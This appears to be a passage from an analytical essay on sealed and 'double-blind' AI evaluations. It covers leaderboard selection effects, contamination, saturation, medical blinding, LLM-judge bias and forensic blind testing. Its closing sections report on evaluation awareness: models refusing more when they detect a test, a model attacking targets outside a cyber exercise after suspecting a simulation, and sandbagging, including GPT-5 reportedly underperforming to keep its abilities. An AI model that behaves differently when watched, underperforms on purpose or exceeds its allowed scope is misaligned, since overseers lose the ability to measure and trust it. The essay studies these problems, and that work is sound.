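The last column is lower because versions of one model often make the same mistakes. If a test has unusually easy questions, all 27 scores rise together, and no version gains an advantage over the others. Only the part of the error that differs between versions contributes to the excess. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ is 0.75. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that the predictions of models built for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, agreed far more than the models' accuracy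 alone would suggest. It also proved that such similarity reduces overfitting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Some companies could withdraw the scores they didn't like, much as a drug company might publish only its most favourable trial.

Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, so they ran an experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's organisers that they were the same. Users' votes gave one copy a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. But a company allowed to keep only the higher rating would have ranked above those four models by luck. Two different versions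 of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that difference may be real.

How much a company gains from testing many versions is less clear. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which are hard to reconcile. The simulated versions also differed in true ability, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, as they acknowledge. Their affiliation does not change the fact that picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to inflate the result, and the test with identical copies is good evidence that chance alone can change a model's rank.

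Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently. A sealed event can prevent this kind of selection more simply, by accepting one frozen entry from each developer. But luck can still inflate the top score. If 27 developers each enter one equally good model and the errors in their scores are independent, the winning score will be about 4 points too high on average. This bias comes from picking the highest score, so it doesn't affect the score of a model named in advance. Ideally, a buyer who wants to know how good the winner is would see it tested again on new items.

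### How much overfitting did researchers find?

The theory describes the worst case. To measure what happens in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had tuned models against the original test sets for almost ten years. The new sets used the same sources and closely followed the original instructions, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original set for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

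Chance could explain only a point or two of the drop. The rest could have come from tuning to the old images or from the new images being harder. To tell these explanations apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If tuning were to blame, the newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of it. Instead, the models with the highest original scores tended to lose less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model with 70% on the old images would therefore score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would score about 68.6%, so the better model's lead would grow from 10 points to about 11.

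Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels. A lower score on a sealed test than on a public one therefore does not by itself show that the public score was inflated, because the sealed questions may be harder.

Kaggle's competitions avoid this problem. The site splits each test set into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part, used once at the end to choose the winner. The split is normally random, so neither part should be harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al.) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions and found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. In 29 of the 34 competitions that used simple accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage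 points in either direction. The other five had small test sets or splits that were not properly random.

One speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items. That puts √(k/n) well above 1, so the worst-case formula allows any amount of overfitting. Yet the public and private scores of the top 10% of submissions differed by only about a point, and the private scores tended to be higher, whereas overfitting would make them lower.

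Reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Competitors also often use similar models, whose errors are correlated. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning research, cites earlier work on tests with many possible answers, whose scores are harder to exploit. Finally, few competitors try to attack the leaderboard.

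Some competitors try to exploit the public leaderboard. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally moved in parallel over 15 years of competitions, with some large discrepancies.

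It is also unclear whether the reassuring results apply when everyone tunes on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes such tuning as common practice. It cites work in which a single model deliberately tuned this way reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how the body handles drugs, but it found no study that had isolated the effect when every model was tuned on the test set.

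Adaptive reuse is therefore a fairly weak reason to seal a large test. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against it. But a task in a sealed test might have only a few hundred items, and developers could exploit scores on a test that small much more easily if they could take it repeatedly. Allowing only one sitting matters most for small tests, which sealing tends to produce.

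### What fresh questions reveal about contamination

Contamination is a separate problem, because a model that has seen the answers can get an inflated score on its first attempt. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure this with GSM1k, a commissioned set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics questions. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models.

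They also checked whether the new problems were harder, which was the issue with the ImageNet comparison. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones, which suggests the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on the new problems, according to the latest version of the paper. (The 13% that Cruz and Aji quote comes from an earlier version.) The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, but the strongest models of the time showed little or none. A model with a gap could still reason. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse but solved more than half of the new problems.

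Zhang and colleagues then asked whether leaked questions explained the gaps. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old questions, since models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have seen. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but there were exceptions. One of the most overfitted models assigned the questions a relatively low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high one, and their developers had found a few of the questions in the training data, but these models showed minimal overfitting. Overfitting may therefore have other causes too, such as training on similar problems or choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

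The good result for the strongest models doesn't carry over to every benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes from memory. Contamination also doesn't always appear as a gap between public and private questions. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on its public and private questions. The two estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did notably better on the public questions than on the private ones. This is encouraging, but the benchmark was new, so its public questions probably had little time to enter training data.

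A model trained on the test questions can outscore a more capable one. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The small model then scored 100% on them, while the much more capable GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. A 7-point lead on 100 questions could be luck, but the swing of more than 22 points between the two sets of questions is too large to be due to chance.

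Memorising 200 questions also raised the small model's score on the fresh questions, which it had never seen, by 21 points from 53%. It may have learned some science, or just how to answer questions in that format. Similarly, *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some of its French-English models on benchmark data, and their scores on certain other benchmarks rose too, by up to 17 points on a set of healthcare questions. Fresh questions remove the advantage of remembering particular answers, but a developer can still gain from practising for a familiar kind of test.

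Cruz and Aji proposed keeping even the types of task secret in response to this kind of practice. Truong and colleagues find some support for the proposal in economic models of incentives. In one, an employer rewards workers on several measures but doesn't reveal which will count most, so the workers have to spread their effort. A developer who doesn't know what a test will contain has a similar reason to improve an AI model broadly. But these results depend on the assumptions, and in some economic models openness works better when people respond to a known test by improving at what it measures instead of gaming it.

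### Why private tests still saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, and private test data did not predict less of it. But only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from privacy. If privacy halved the rate of saturation from about 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

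The study also mainly selected benchmarks in sustained use. A private test that developers return to for years still gives them feedback and lets them prepare for a known format, which a single sitting does not.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate saturation from the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores. They divide the gap by an estimate of its standard error to get a ratio R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the leading scores are too close to tell apart. When they estimate the error, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large tests from dominating the results.

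Suppose the top score is 95% and the fifth is 92%. The index is then about 0.86 (high saturation) on a test of 400 items, but about 0.48 (moderate) on a test of 10,000. One of the study's main findings, that larger tests are less saturated, is therefore partly built into the formula. The other consistent predictor was age. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own.

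Neither finding shows whether secrecy prevents contamination, because the index does not measure what a model has seen. If five models score about 80% on a public test and one of them is then trained on the answers and reaches 95%, the gap widens and the index falls, so contamination makes the test look less saturated. A set of simple addition problems could stay secret and still be saturated on the first day, because every leading model would get them all right.

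## What does blinding protect against in medicine, and does it do the same for AI tests?

The partners in the Gemini pilot called it "double-blind", a term from clinical trials. In a trial, blinding keeps people from knowing which patients received the treatment being tested and which received something else, such as a placebo. The pilot instead kept the model's weights and the test prompts secret. It therefore protected against different errors, and evidence that blinding works in medicine doesn't automatically apply to it.

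### Who can be blinded in a trial

Blinding patients and doctors in a medical trial protects against performance bias, which occurs when knowing who got which treatment changes how patients behave or how doctors care for them. In a trial of a new painkiller, a patient who knows that she got the placebo may look for other treatment or leave the trial. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review which found that patients who know they are in the control group drop out more often than those who know they are on the new treatment. A doctor who knows who got the placebo may watch those patients more closely or prescribe them something extra.

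Blinding outcome assessors, the people who judge the results, protects against detection bias (also called observer bias). An assessor who expects the new treatment to work may decide that a half-closed wound has healed if the patient was on that treatment, but that a similar wound has not healed if the patient was on the placebo. Patients who rate their own pain are also assessors, so blinding them addresses both kinds of bias.

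Finally, a trial can blind the statistician by labelling the groups A and B. The statistician then decides which odd readings to exclude without knowing which treatment the exclusions favour. There is almost no evidence on how much this matters, though it seems sensible. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding, and only two had looked at statisticians. One had too little data, and the result of the other was very uncertain.

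Laboratories use the same idea in a blinded assay, in which they measure samples without knowing where the samples came from. Suppose a laboratory is measuring a protein in 200 blood samples, half of them from treated patients. Someone outside the laboratory puts a random code on each tube, shuffles the tubes and keeps the list that links codes to patients. Nobody opens the list until the laboratory has measured every sample and handed over its final results.

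The codes stop a technician from repeating a surprisingly high reading only when it comes from a treated patient. Shuffling keeps a machine's drift during the day from affecting one group more than the other. Locking the results before breaking the code prevents anyone from discarding an inconvenient reading after learning which group it belongs to.

### How much difference blinding makes

The most direct way to measure detection bias is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In 2012, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues combined 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

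For each trial they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that treatment failed in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. A figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then compared the two kinds of assessor:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

If blinding made no difference, this ratio would be 1. It averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

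Very few doubtful judgements were enough to produce this bias, since changing the verdict on a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed it. In a hypothetical trial with 100 patients in each group, suppose blinded assessors count 40 failures among treated patients and 50 among controls, which gives an odds ratio of (40/60) ÷ (50/50), or 0.67. If an unblinded assessor counts six of the 40 failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to (34/66) ÷ (50/50), or 0.52. Those six changes, 3% of the 200 verdicts, exaggerate the odds ratio by 23%.

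The MetaBLIND study, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), instead compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded trials of the same question. It used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling the trials on one question, which together covered 1,153 trials. Its five main results use the same kind of ratio, so a figure below 1 again means that unblinded trials were more favourable to the treatment.

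| Who was or wasn't blinded | Outcome | Meta-analyses | Average ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by the patients | 18 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare staff | Decisions by staff, such as readmission | 29 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Healthcare staff | Assessed by blinded observers or patients | 13 | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
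| Outcome assessors | Subjective, reported by observers | 46 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of these shows a clear average effect. The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who still recommended blinding wherever it is feasible.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An average ratio of 0.90, which would be a 10% exaggeration, lies inside both the 2012 interval and the MetaBLIND interval for outcome assessors. The studies also covered different kinds of trial. Of the 21 trials in the 2012 review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and 17 had highly subjective outcomes.

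Separate trials also differ in ways other than blinding. Unblinded trials may, for example, admit a wider range of patients and control their treatment less strictly. If that makes the treatment look less effective, it could cancel out the exaggeration from unblinded assessors. Some trials that count as blinded may not have stayed blinded, because side effects can reveal who is on the drug. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patients avoids most of these problems, but few trials do this, and those that do may not be typical.

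Other comparisons between trials have also given mixed results. Pitre and colleagues combined 12 studies of blinding outcome assessors and got a ratio of 0.82, while *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four and got 1.01. The effect may also depend on what a trial measures. MetaBLIND's main analyses covered only intended benefits. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects and found that odds ratios for harm were about 32% lower when patients were not blinded.

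Blinding assessors is therefore probably worthwhile when they have to use judgement, but its average effect could be anywhere from small to large. It is also unclear whether bias grows with the subjectivity of the outcome. The 2012 review found more bias in the most subjective outcomes, but the trend was not statistically significant, and MetaBLIND found no clear trend.

### Which of these roles exist in an AI test?

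Most of the people in a trial have a rough counterpart in an AI test.

| Role in an AI test | Nearest role in a trial | What organisers can hide | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Maker of the drug | The questions | Preparing the model for those questions |
| Model | Patient | The fact that it is a test | Different behaviour under test |
| Test author | Designer of the trial's measurements | Which models have entered | Questions that suit or trip up a particular model |
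| Grader | Outcome assessor | Which model wrote each answer | More generous marks for some models |
| Analyst | Statistician | Which scores belong to which model | Rules that favour a particular model |

Blinding in AI tests is most like blinding in medicine when it applies to graders and analysts. Vals AI reported two very different scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond that depended only on how it counted refusals, which shows how much an analyst's choices can matter. An analyst who saw only "model A" and "model B" would find it harder to choose the rule that helped a favourite. Hróbjartsson and colleagues took a similar precaution in their review. Some of them blanked out every passage that compared the blinded and unblinded results before others scored the trials for possible flaws.

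The comparison with medicine is weaker for the model. A patient in a blinded trial normally knows she is in a trial but not which treatment she is getting. A model taking a test isn't assigned to a treatment group, so there is no assignment to hide from it.

Hiding questions from a developer is more like allocation concealment than blinding. Allocation concealment stops the staff who enrol patients in a trial from knowing which group the next patient will join. If they knew, a doctor who believed in the new drug could delay enrolling a very sick patient until the next place was in the placebo group. Trial staff have often used sealed, opaque envelopes to prevent this. They can open each envelope once the patient has joined, so the method works even in a trial of surgery, where the surgeon can't be blinded.

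A sealed AI test works like allocation concealment in a medical trial, where a sealed envelope hides the next patient's group until the patient is enrolled, so that a doctor can't fit patients to groups. The test hides its questions until the developer has committed to a model, so that the developer can't fit the model to them. The questions can be released afterwards without spoiling that result. MetaBLIND gives a rough idea of how much allocation concealment matters in medicine. For subjective outcomes, trials without adequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by about 12%, although the interval just included no effect.

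Isaac and colleagues use an exam to introduce the pilot, and this is an even closer comparison because the danger is that someone prepares for the questions. The 36% exaggeration by unblinded assessors is not evidence for sealing, since it reflects biased grading, which can happen even if the questions never leak. A developer can also gain from seeing the questions when the grader is fair.

### Is "double-blind" the right name for the Gemini pilot?

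In the pilot, AVERI staff graded the answers themselves and knew that the model was Gemini. In a clinical trial, they would count as unblinded assessors. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, which protected Google's property but did not make the grading fairer. Google could not see the prompts, which protected the test the way exam security does. A reader who knows the term "blinding" from medicine could easily think that the graders did not know whose answers they were marking.

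The name "double-blind" can reasonably be defended, because each of the two parties had a secret that the other wasn't supposed to see. Academic journals already use the term similarly, when authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Medicine also uses it inconsistently. Moustgaard and colleagues call it ambiguous because it doesn't specify which people were blinded. According to training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, 26% of journal articles gave no information about blinding except that the trial was "double blind".

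But in medicine, "blind" always concerns who received which treatment, and nothing in the pilot corresponds to that. Bucknall and colleagues call the problem "mutual privacy", and OpenMined, whose software ran the pilot, also describes the aim as "mutual confidentiality". Either term would be clearer, and would leave "blind" for tests in which graders don't know which model they are grading.

### Hiding model names from graders

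Some AI tests have little need for blinded graders. If software checks whether a model's code works, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Death is a similar outcome in clinical trials because it leaves little room for judgement. Blinding matters more when graders must judge whether medical advice is complete or an essay is persuasive.

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from its human voters, as Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. This prevents voters from choosing a model because they see a famous name, but they may still recognise its style.

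Many tests now use AI models as graders, and the name attached to a text can also affect the scores they give. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that text labelled "Claude" got higher scores and text labelled "Gemini" got lower ones, whichever model had written it. False labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse some rankings.

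Newer graders may be less biased by model names. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five language models from 2026 as judges and found no bias from model names in any of them. However, all five were biased by the length of an answer, and hiding names does not correct that.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested the effect of changing only a document's filename. On average, AI judges slightly preferred texts labelled as written by people to those labelled as written by AI. Larger effects depended on the particular text, so a label might raise one score and lower another. These effects could largely cancel out over thousands of items, but they might not in a sealed test with a few dozen essays. The paper recommends scrambling filenames and other metadata before grading, which takes almost no effort.

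A grader may also favour its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this bias from differences in quality and writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and each did this 30 times. All ten then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Because the models only chose from a list, the selections contained no distinctive prose.

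Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and some judges were more generous. After accounting for both differences and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between selections, Chae and colleagues found an average difference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

They then added labels to selections that each judge had rated about equally. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) had found something similar with an older model, GPT-4o, which showed minimal bias when blinded but awarded itself more wins when told which answers were its own.

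These results make hiding names look like a complete solution, but a study with ordinary written answers suggests otherwise. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the measure of bias was

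bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

The bias is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If a model puts its own answer third and the other judges put it at 4.2 on average, the bias is 1.2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, and the average bias over all the questions was 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 0.09 places.

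A small part of the 1.22 comes from ranking itself, because a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. If every judge did this equally, raising its own answer by about 1.07 places would produce the result. The measure also doesn't show which judge was right. A model that tends to write long, cautious answers might rank any such answer highly, which would give its own answers an advantage even if it didn't recognise them.

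The difference between the two studies fits this explanation. Chae and colleagues removed the prose and found almost no preference, while Ansari and colleagues kept it and found a clear one. This isn't proof, because the tasks also differed in other ways. But Ansari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI judges rated text that was predictable to them higher than people did, and a model's own text is likely to be predictable to it. Hiding names therefore removes only one source of the problem, much as a well-matched placebo can't keep a trial blind if the real drug has obvious side effects.

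To deal with the rest, organisers have to choose their graders carefully. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. On a panel of eight, a single vote that is 1.22 places too favourable improves an answer's average rank by only about 0.15. But a developer with no model on the panel would not get that advantage, so leaving out each judge's vote on its own answers would be fairer. Even this may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family and models that behave like them.

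Organisers could combine these precautions with the procedure for a blinded assay. They would collect every model's answers, remove names and metadata, give each answer a random code and shuffle them. Graders would submit final marks before anyone opened the list matching codes to models. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a commit-reveal protocol for scoring. In such a protocol, graders could publish a hash of their marks before the marks themselves, as the LLM Olympiad would do with its tasks. Any change they made to a mark after learning the names would then be detectable.

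This would work even for a test of one model, like AVERI's, if the evaluator mixed in coded answers from other models. The extra grading would take time, and graders might still guess which answers came from the model under test, but they wouldn't know for certain.

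## Do test-takers perform differently when they know it is a test?

Random codes can hide from a grader which model wrote an answer, but the model may still have recognised the test while writing it. Laboratories that analyse patients' samples and crime evidence have dealt with a human version of this problem for decades. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents it knows and checks the laboratory's results. Most of these samples are declared, so the analysts know that they are taking a test but not what the answers are. Blind samples arrive disguised as routine work. (Unlike in a clinical trial, "blind" here means unaware of the test itself.)

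A declared sample is much like an item in a sealed evaluation, because its answer is secret but anyone can see it is a test.

### Declared and blind samples

In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control published a blind study in the medical journal JAMA of 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics sent in prepared samples as if they came from patients, and the laboratories missed many of the drugs. Error rates on samples that contained a drug ranged across laboratories from 11% to 94% for barbiturates and from 0% to 100% for cocaine. False positives were generally rarer, but they reached 66% for methadone at the worst laboratory.

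Laboratories appeared much more accurate in declared tests of the time. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that accuracy was usually 90% to 95% in one programme with about 350 laboratories, and 94.9% in another with 465. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. An analyst who recognises a test sample can run it twice or ask a colleague to check it.

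But extra care may not explain the whole gap. The declared and blind figures come from different groups of laboratories, and the samples may have differed in difficulty. A laboratory whose equipment can't detect a drug at a given strength will miss it no matter how careful the analyst is.

A modern programme found far fewer errors. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence from criminal cases, began slipping mock cases into its analysts' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it did this in six laboratory sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. In the programme's early years, analysts completed 901 mock cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised only about 6% of them as tests.

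The firearms section completed 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021, again with no unsatisfactory results. But examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive when there was a definite right answer about whether two pieces of fired evidence came from the same gun. The sample is also small. Even if the true error rate were nearly 6% of cases, 51 cases without an error would still happen about one time in 20.

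Houston's figures estimate how well the laboratory does in routine work. They don't show how much disguising the tests affects performance, because there is no matching set of results from declared tests to compare them with. Analysts who know that some of their cases are fake may also take more care with all of them, so the results may not apply to laboratories that don't use disguised tests.

### Why few laboratories disguise their tests

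A vendor can send the same declared test samples to hundreds of laboratories, but a disguised sample has to fit one laboratory's routine. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that ordinary proficiency tests differ from real cases in packaging, paperwork and distribution. Before the Houston programme began, its staff had to study how each section worked and received evidence.

Labs that test their analysts with mock cases also have to keep making new ones. According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, Houston makes its mock evidence in-house and aims for a number of mock cases equal to 5% of the cases each section completed the previous year. A section that completed 2,000 cases would need 100 mock ones, and its analysts would spend time on these while real cases waited.

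Disguising a test can also make it somewhat less independent. In Houston, the laboratory's own quality staff create the samples and know the expected answers. An outside body would need someone already involved in the process to submit the samples, as the methadone clinics did for the 1985 study.

Accreditation requires crime laboratories to take regular proficiency tests, but the tests need not be blind, meaning disguised as real cases. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) expanded its blind testing programme, it said that analysts in every US crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test. Blind cases reveal more than declared tests because they go through the whole system, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report, so they can expose a mislabelled tube or a lost form as well as a mistake in the analysis. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program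 in Blood Alcohol Analysis* gives this as a reason for the 317 blind blood alcohol cases that Houston submitted in just under three years.

### How well can models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

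In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method and tried it on 12 models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They asked each model up to five two-choice questions about each transcript, such as whether someone would use the output or score it, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The models' AUROC for telling test transcripts from real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but it is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so current models may well do better.

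These figures depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. All the models they compared also tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more real. A study that took most of its real conversations from Claude would therefore make models look better at telling tests from real use.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives an upper limit on how often it recognises a test, because the question itself prompts the model to look for signs of one. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards also doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering.

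Researchers can read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. This probably undercounts awareness, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models with what the models wrote. The researchers built a detector from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation. At the best point in each model, the detector separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers showed any.

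*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that six different measurements barely correlated with each other. A single percentage for a model's evaluation awareness therefore means little unless the evaluator explains how they measured it.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The easiest experiment is to tell models that they are being tested (a declared test). Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open-weight models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, preceded by different notes. The table shows how much more often the models refused with each note than with none.

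| Note before the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A machine-style tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| A plain statement that this is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

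Telling these models in this way that they were taking a safety test would make them look safer than they are in ordinary use. But some of the increase may have come from the mention of safety, which could prompt a model to be careful even if it had no concept of a test. The experiment also doesn't show how often models would recognise a test without being told.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied cases in which a model's reasoning raised, unprompted, the possibility that it was being tested. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and sorted the answers by whether the reasoning mentioned a test and, if so, what kind. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning showed no awareness of a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety.

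Some requests may both look more like safety tests and be easier to refuse, which would exaggerate the difference. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same requests, the gap between the two kinds of awareness fell from 37 points to 32, which is still large. They also inserted such thoughts into the model's reasoning to test whether the thoughts caused the refusals. The insertions had an effect, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of which kind led to more refusals, so this evidence is hard to use. The percentages also don't describe harmful requests in general, because Zhuang and Aranguri chose the 55 requests that produced the most awareness.

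Other studies found smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than its earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to such thoughts in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

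Recognising a test could also make behaviour worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from simulated cybersecurity exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran on the model. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. If it attacked only when it knew that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

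### Deliberate underperformance

A model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines it as strategic underperformance when doing well would conflict with some objective. Ordinary sensitivity to context is different. A model that gives shorter answers because a prompt looks like a multiple-choice exam may lose marks, but this isn't deception. Refusing more requests after reading a note about safety isn't necessarily deceptive either.

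A lower score alone doesn't show whether a model is deliberately underperforming or is just sensitive to the test's format. To tell these apart, evaluators can keep the questions the same and change only the consequences of a high score. If performance falls only when a high score would have bad consequences for the model, sensitivity to the format can't be the reason.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which the model understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly on each version of the test. Its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its conduct in 52% of the samples where high scores carried this risk, and in none of the samples from the comparison versions.

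A test that finds no underperformance is only partly reassuring, because a model that realises it is being checked for this has a good reason to answer correctly. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities, so deliberate underperformance is not a purely theoretical concern.

### A secret question can still look like a test

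Sealing prevents a model from remembering a question, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested. The clues may include an unusually tidy problem, a fixed answer format, or a fictional company whose confidential information is unusually easy to find.

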